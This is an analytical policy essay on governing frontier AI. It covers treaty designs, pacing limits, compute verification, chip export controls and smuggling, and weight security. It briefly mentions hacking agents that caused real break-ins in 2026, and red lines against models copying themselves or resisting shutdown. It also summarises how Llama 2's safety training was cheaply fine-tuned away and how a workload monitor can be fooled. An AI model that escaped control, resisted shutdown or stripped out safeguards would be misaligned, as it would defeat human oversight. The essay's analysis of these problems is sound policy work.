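Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would use compute only to decide which models need auditing. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold would have to undergo audits of the model, the company's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Development of a large model could continue if it passed, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid such a model even if it behaved well.

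The conditional treaty would burden developers less, so governments would probably find it easier to accept. But it depends on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's score considerably. They also quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Certification would be hard because dangerous failures can be rare. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. If failures occurred at that rate and independently of one another, an auditor who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one.

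The value of a test therefore depends on who has to prove what. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. Answering hard questions about biology, for example, is not the same as helping a beginner make a weapon. He recommends tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with a model's help. Another proposal, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would instead make developers produce positive evidence of safety. This rule suits a treaty better, since developers control the evidence and would otherwise gain by looking less hard for danger. With today's tests, though, it could amount to a ban on very capable models, because no developer can prove that such a model is safe.

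### Red lines for uses and behaviours

Many people who disagree about limits on compute can agree that an AI system should never start a nuclear war. In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. In it, more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former heads of state, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Governments have not reached such an agreement, and less than a month remains.

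The campaign's organisers suggested two kinds of examples. Some are uses that people choose, such as giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. The others are behaviours of the system, such as copying itself without permission or resisting shutdown. A government can punish an official who orders mass surveillance, but punishment cannot deter a model from copying itself, so somebody has to find out beforehand whether the model can and would do it. A red line on behaviour needs the same tests as a limit on capability, though fewer of them.

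Bans on uses of AI leave research and ordinary products alone, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that regulating uses can be as onerous as regulating models, and often much more so, because the duties fall on everyone who uses the technology. Use bans would also have done little about the break-ins of 2026, since nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had chosen to attack the organisations affected.

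Rules on how companies work would cover such accidents better. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In principle, such a rule could forbid developers to test hacking agents on machines that can reach the internet, and an auditor could check the network without measuring the agent's intelligence. In the first part of their essay, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Auditable rules would strengthen that case, because each government could more easily catch the other cheating.

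### Limits on the pace

In November 2026 the leading American companies began to discuss limits that would rise over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would loosen as developers demonstrated better safeguards. Companies would adopt these limits voluntarily, but a treaty could make them law.

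OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the main training run. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability before seeing it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens of a text, its perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers already track.

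A limit on perplexity would solve one problem with a compute cap. If a better method lets a company train an equally good predictor with a third of the compute, the compute count falls but the perplexity stays the same, so a perplexity limit would not need to be corrected every year.

A limit based on pretraining loss would miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that losses are also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

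Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Gaming would be easy because a company would only need a worse score. It could leave the kind of text used in the test out of pretraining, then teach the missing skills later. Kaplan's objections are convincing against perplexity as the only measure, though Pachocki had also suggested using others alongside it.

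Developers could also reach a fixed limit much sooner than negotiators expected if AI progress suddenly sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If negotiators set the next limit 0.05 below the current level, developers would take more than two years to reach it at the earlier rate, but only about four months at the later one. These figures measure perplexity on a small set of OpenAI's own code, so the trend on other text may differ.

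Another approach would limit the work instead of the result. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the compute companies spend on improving their models. Deciding which work counts is difficult. A company that trains a model to find security flaws could call this safety research, although the training also makes the model better at hacking. Counting everything a company does would close this loophole but leave less compute for real safety work. Westover and Sheffield would exempt some safety work and product development, and count doubtful cases as capability work.

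Companies have so far restrained themselves only a little. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, says OpenAI's principles amount to no limits. His criticism is fair as long as each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, but the same principles could stop a company for years if an outside body decided.

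### Objections to limits as such

The most obvious loss would be the good that better AI might have done. Dario Amodei wants to slow progress, but he also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep today's models and develop narrow ones, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Relying on current and narrow models works for a delay of a year or two but not for decades, since some cures may depend on general models that nobody would be allowed to train. The argument about extinction depends on the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower.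 A lower risk could still justify a long delay, but less clearly.

Restrictions on research also face a legal obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research in the United States would be a "classic prior restraint", in which the government stops speech before publication. American courts rarely allow this, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Aaron Scher is also a lead author of the MIRI draft, which defends the restrictions by arguing that governments already restrict nuclear research and that a compute cap fails without similar limits on AI research. The arithmetic of threefold progress supports the second claim. But the draft's promise to keep the restrictions narrow is doubtful, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one.

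Critics can also object that any threshold is arbitrary when nobody knows where danger begins. The MIRI draft responds by setting the limit low and adjusting it later. This makes sense if going too far would be irreversible, but the drawback is that the cap is low enough to cover models such as DeepSeek-R1, which people have used widely without catastrophe. Frequent reviews would reduce this drawback. Miotti and Wasil want governments to review their threshold at least once a year, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviews as often as every couple of months.

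The objection that limits protect incumbents is harder to answer. Under the MIRI draft, a company that already owned a model above the cap could keep selling it, while a newcomer could not legally train a rival. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company was ahead. A cap would also stop the leader from extending its lead, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its advantage under theirs, but neither effect would help newcomers. To help them, a treaty would have to regulate how the owners of existing models sell access, or share the benefits in some other way.

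A government that tracks chips, approves training runs and questions researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider the present course worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of it. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because the new powers would exist from the first day whether or not superintelligence ever came. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. These could work where courts are independent. In an authoritarian state, a treaty that required the government to monitor AI researchers would give the police another reason to watch them, and foreign inspectors could do little to stop that.

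## How compliance could be checked

Inspectors could start counting the chips in large data centres almost at once, but they cannot yet reliably establish what those chips are computing. Verification would require both, as well as finding hidden data centres and, under a treaty like the MIRI draft, forbidden research. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks, so a strong check in one area cannot make up for a weak one in another.

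Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

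If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. In the simple game between Washington and Beijing, detection that good would make up for most of the trust the two sides lack. But the layers are only partly independent, since a small and loyal group of violators could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

### Finding the chips that already exist

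Each government would declare its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this could be done immediately, as long as governments let the inspectors in.

Inspectors on such a visit would not see undeclared chips. Governments can search for those through sales records, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own that many.

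The limit of 16 fits the draft's thresholds for training runs. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then deliver 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. They would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, but about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Larger clusters are much faster:

| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
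|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues cite threefold annual progress. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years to give the same protection.

A nearly complete count might not be enough either. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors missed 0.1% of two million chips, those 2,000 chips could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. The MIRI draft's notes describe sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably easy, and those with 1,000 as uncertain. Physical counting therefore works now for the largest data centres, but not reliably for clusters that could break a low cap within weeks.

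### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to follow because they come from few factories. Inspectors could record each chip's identifier at the factory, later check random samples in data centres, and witness the chips' destruction. Baker and colleagues call this verifying the chain of custody. It needs no new technology, but it needs inspectors in several countries, including at China's own chip factories. Inspectors could still miss undeclared factories or chips diverted on the way to a data centre.

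Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The test would reveal only a rough location, which may make it more acceptable than an on-site inspection. But if somebody extracted the secret key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

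### Establishing what the chips compute

A room full of chips looks much the same whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Inspectors would therefore ask the operator to declare what the chips had done, then check that the declared work took place and that it accounts for all the chips' time.

The second check, compute accounting, is very sensitive to small errors. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for them only to within 5%, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained. At the speed assumed above, that is enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or five times the MIRI cap. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap of this size every 30 days would take about 19 months to add up to a violation. A higher cap is therefore much easier to verify, but it also permits more dangerous models.

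Inspectors could check that declared work took place by re-running random parts of it on chips they trust. If an operator had falsified 1% of a very long record, re-running 100 random segments would expose at least one false segment about 63% of the time, and re-running 500 would do so more than 99% of the time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this idea to customers who want to know that an AI provider is using the model they paid for. The provider records intermediate results, and the customer recomputes selected blocks in a protected part of a processor. If the provider has substituted another model, the results will not match. However, a state would have far more resources than an ordinary provider, and Baker and colleagues warn that it might fabricate records that pass.

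Re-running declared work also cannot detect work that the operator did not declare, but physical sensors might. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Monitoring software learned the pattern of current that permitted work produced, then raised an alarm when the current departed from it. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. In two earlier tests in 2026, software trained on examples of forbidden work was 97% to 98% accurate overall, but much less accurate against some disguises missing from those examples.

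Kimpson's result is encouraging, but it comes from a small model on a single chip. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson also found that if the operator corrupts the original recording of permitted work, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to control that recording closely and test the monitor with known examples of training.

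Network taps would give inspectors more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures all the traffic into and out of a cluster for later checking, but it is still only a schematic design. To see everything that chips send one another inside the cluster, engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler measure, restricting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. This would hinder training across many groups, which requires a great deal of outside data, but would still let the chips answer questions in text, which requires little. The method would need only minor changes to existing equipment, although better ways to train over slow connections would weaken it.

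In principle, chips could provide the clearest evidence by signing a record of the code and data they used. Some already support confidential computing, which protects data even from the machine's owner while a program runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates hardware proof of which model produced an answer as "near-term", meaning that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. Proving to a rival state that no other work took place is much harder. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken chip security, and that manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

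Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips after several months of focused work. That may be realistic for building and installing them, but experts would also have to test the devices against attacks by a well-funded state. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years, because the weapons move around and armies will not open them to inspection.

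### Hidden data centres and forbidden research

Satellites can photograph construction and detect waste heat, and intelligence services can follow unusual purchases of power and cooling equipment. A site with 100,000 chips draws well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, but one with 1,000 chips needs only about 1.5 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for buildings.

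People who work at a hidden site could also reveal it. To encourage this, Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards and regular private meetings between staff and inspectors. Training a leading model has usually involved many people. The report on OpenAI's GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and the one on Google's Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, at least one would do so about 95% of the time. With 20 people the chance would be about 18%, and AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs. A government could also make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff and watching them.

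Forbidden research is the hardest thing to detect, because a better training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These methods could start now and would probably make a large programme difficult to hide, but their success against a handful of people with ordinary computers is speculative. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detectors could make interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

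### Missiles, chemicals and nuclear material

Three existing models show how differently states can organise inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compare them using a database of arms control agreements:

| System | Inspectors | Scale | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Americans and Soviets inspected each other | 30 Americans at one missile factory for 13 years | Hard to extend to many countries |
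| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | International staff | About 100 people | States do not use its strongest power |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International staff | About 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities | Relies heavily on what states declare |

American inspectors lived beside the factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without much disruption. They point out that no comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will cause harm. Kimpson's probe can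 recognise training, but it can't show whether a model is dangerous.

Stationing 30 inspectors at each of 100 large data centres would take 3,000 people, about 30 times as many inspectors as the OPCW has. An AI inspectorate would probably have to rely on remote monitoring between visits, as the IAEA does. Recruiting would also be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, so it regularly loses experienced people.

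The OPCW's strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one at any site in another party's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it. No party has ever demanded one, even after the Syrian government used chemical weapons. Accusing another state is politically risky, particularly if it has a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want unusual readings from AI data centres to trigger inspections automatically. Governments would then not have to accuse each other, but the monitors would first have to produce far fewer false alarms.

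The MIRI draft has a weaker version of the challenge inspection. It allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but every member of its executive council must agree to each one. The council would begin with the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. The chemical weapons rule would be better, because under it no country can veto an inspection alone.

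### The treaty that had no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores its verification strength at 18.82 out of 100, compared with 58.69 for the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The scores are less precise than the decimals suggest, since the researchers chose the weights themselves, but the gap is large.

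The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other parties could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments had long been suspicious but learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

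Vladimir Pasechnik's defection from the Soviet biological weapons programme supports the case for protecting whistleblowers. But the programme had far more staff than any AI model has had contributors, and it still took more than 15 years for one of its senior scientists to expose it. A large workforce alone is therefore weak protection against secret violations in a closed state.

Governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and company secrets at risk. AI raises much the same problem, because a data centre, like a laboratory, can be used for both harmless and forbidden work.

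### Inspecting without exposing secrets

An inspector who could copy an AI model's weights could take a product worth billions of dollars. Customers' data or information about military systems could be even more sensitive. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between openness to inspectors and security, which also arose in the nuclear talks, the transparency-security tradeoff.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects confidential information during inspections through managed access. A government may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers before inspectors enter, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. This works for chemicals because an inspector can take a sample without looking at a computer, but an AI inspector needs evidence about the computation itself.

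Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together:

1. As the operator's chips work, approved equipment produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the data without revealing it.
2. The operator later sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre, which checks that they match the code.
3. The centre runs the agreed tests and releases only the results.

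If each test gives only a pass or a fail, 1,000 tests reveal at most 1,000 bits. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contain 1.6 trillion bits. A rival could still learn from the results how capable the model was, but could not reconstruct a usable copy from them.

Both sides would have to trust the centre's hardware and the tests. The operator would want to read the test code to make sure it could not steal anything, while the inspecting side would want to keep some questions secret so that the operator could not prepare for them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a small version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, running safety tests on confidential-computing hardware. But those partners were cooperating, whereas the United States and China would each have to assume that the other might attack the system.

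Armed forces and intelligence services would probably resist inspection most. The MIRI draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated monitoring there. This may be necessary to get either great power to sign, but it makes the treaty depend most on untested technology at the sites where governments have the most to hide. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments could keep new AI data centres away from secret military equipment without waiting for a treaty, so that inspectors could later enter the data centres without seeing the equipment.

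## How the spread of chips and models is restricted

Governments can restrict the spread of AI without a treaty or foreign inspectors, because each decides what may leave its own territory. Chips are the easiest to restrict, since they are physical objects made in a few factories. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and a training method can spread through a published paper or an engineer who remembers it. American chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though they are widely evaded. Restricting a model with a dangerous ability works only until somebody publishes another model with that ability, which has recently taken months.

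### Chips and the machines that make them

Controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines have held up best. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The United States restricted other chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. Chinese factories responded by printing fine circuits in several passes on older machines, which is slower and wastes more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen, though it had not yet produced working chips.

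The US Commerce Department also controls the chips themselves. Its rules cover chips made abroad, because nearly all advanced ones depend on American technology. It barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Since December 2025 it has licensed some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from an older generation. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China.

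Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually avoid the ban legally by renting chips in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since 19 November, that closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep such customers.

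The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. At 40% of full speed, that many chips would need about 38 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP but more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold is thus high enough for ordinary business but too low for the largest training runs.

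Some gaps remain. The rule counts data centres together only if they operate as one, so a developer could try to rent just under the limit at each of many separate sites. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### How restricted chips reach China

Smugglers usually work through a company in a third country that orders chips under its own name. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found only about 86,000 of the imported chips, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and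 six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

In another case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. An exporter could have noticed the problem before shipping by asking where the buyer planned to run them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies purchases by Chinese universities as another likely route.

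Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and news investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales.

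An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure for that year is similar, but this is only weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Nanos and colleagues, using different evidence, say more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They also show that China records 75 times more server imports of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan records as exports to China. The trade figures include ordinary servers, but the high average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia suggests that many contain AI chips.

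In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as quoted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

If a Chinese developer gathered a tenth of the estimated 660,000 smuggled chips in one cluster, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. A treaty would therefore fail if it relied on today's export controls to keep frontier training out of a country.

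### Whether the controls have slowed China

Export controls can hinder AI developers even when some chips are smuggled past them. Smuggled chips are more expensive, come without normal support and often end up scattered among many buyers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. But American companies also started earlier and have far more capital, so nobody can say exactly how much of the lead comes from the controls.

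Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad. A simple calculation converts that ratio into time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer with g times less compute can match today's leading model after ln g / ln 3 years. The table gives Rhodium Group's ratios for 2030, with the delay that this formula implies:

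| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times (18 months) | 3 times (12 months) |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times (31 months) | 5 times (18 months) |

These estimates of the delay are probably too high. Rhodium Group's ratio for 2027 is about 6 without stricter enforcement, which would imply a delay of 20 months. But an Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. A company with fewer chips can narrow the gap by concentrating them on one training run and by learning from rivals' papers and products.

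Critics of strict controls, including Huang, argue that such controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. In the table, strict controls with fast Chinese growth lead to the same ratio as looser controls with slow growth, so a policy that provoked China into rapid expansion could cancel its benefit. Supporters answer that China is already pursuing self-sufficiency as fast as it can. They also argue that American companies can risk slowing down only if Chinese ones slow down too. That argument is consistent, but Beijing would have to accept a pause that preserves an American lead.

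### Guarding model weights, methods and people

A developer that keeps its weights secret has to protect a file that can fit on a single drive. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the same theft would take about six months. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, but they do little to stop an employee who can reach the storage itself.

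Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They concluded that developers could not yet withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, and would probably need government help to do so. Companies do most of the work of protecting weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an American export classification for certain model weights, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the classification in November 2026.

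Officials have since relied on improvised measures. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the restrictions later ended (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Companies can close suspicious accounts, but a distiller's questions may look much like a busy customer's.

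Methods are even harder to contain. Researchers publish many of them, and export law generally exempts published research. Companies protect the rest through secrecy agreements and trade-secret law. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Governments also restrict people's work and travel. Since 2022 American citizens and residents have needed permission to support advanced chipmaking in China, and Chinese authorities have reportedly discouraged leading AI researchers from travelling to the United States. But engineers who legally change jobs still take years of experience with them, which licence officers cannot inspect.

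### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls. The Ministry of Commerce notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers 23 AI technologies involving models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and was open for public comment until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it.

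China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. They would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft also covers some AI chip designs.

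Other large models would need a licence. Yuyuan Tantian gives the thresholds as more than 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the top ten in the world. Chan notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold.

The exceptions are so broad that the draft would change little at first. It does not cover technology that is already public, or foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. Companies that release open-source technology would get a licence almost automatically. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered under the interim rules and gone ahead with open releases, Yuyuan Tantian reports. But Beijing would learn of important releases beforehand and would have a legal way to stop one. In July, officials talked to Alibaba and other companies about restricting foreign access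 to China's best models, according to AsiaOne. Analysts warned that month that a change of policy could be near because Chinese models were approaching the frontier, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026).

### Why nobody can recall a released model

In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded the file and could keep sharing it directly. A developer that hosts a model can fix a dangerous fault for every user by updating its own servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can still publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

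A determined user can also undo a model's safety training. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 models by training them a little further on examples of harmful requests that received helpful answers. They used a single chip and spent less than $200 on each model.

A control on a closed model works only until an open model catches up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, measured on an index that combines many tests. The gap changes with each major release and can differ for particular skills, such as hacking.

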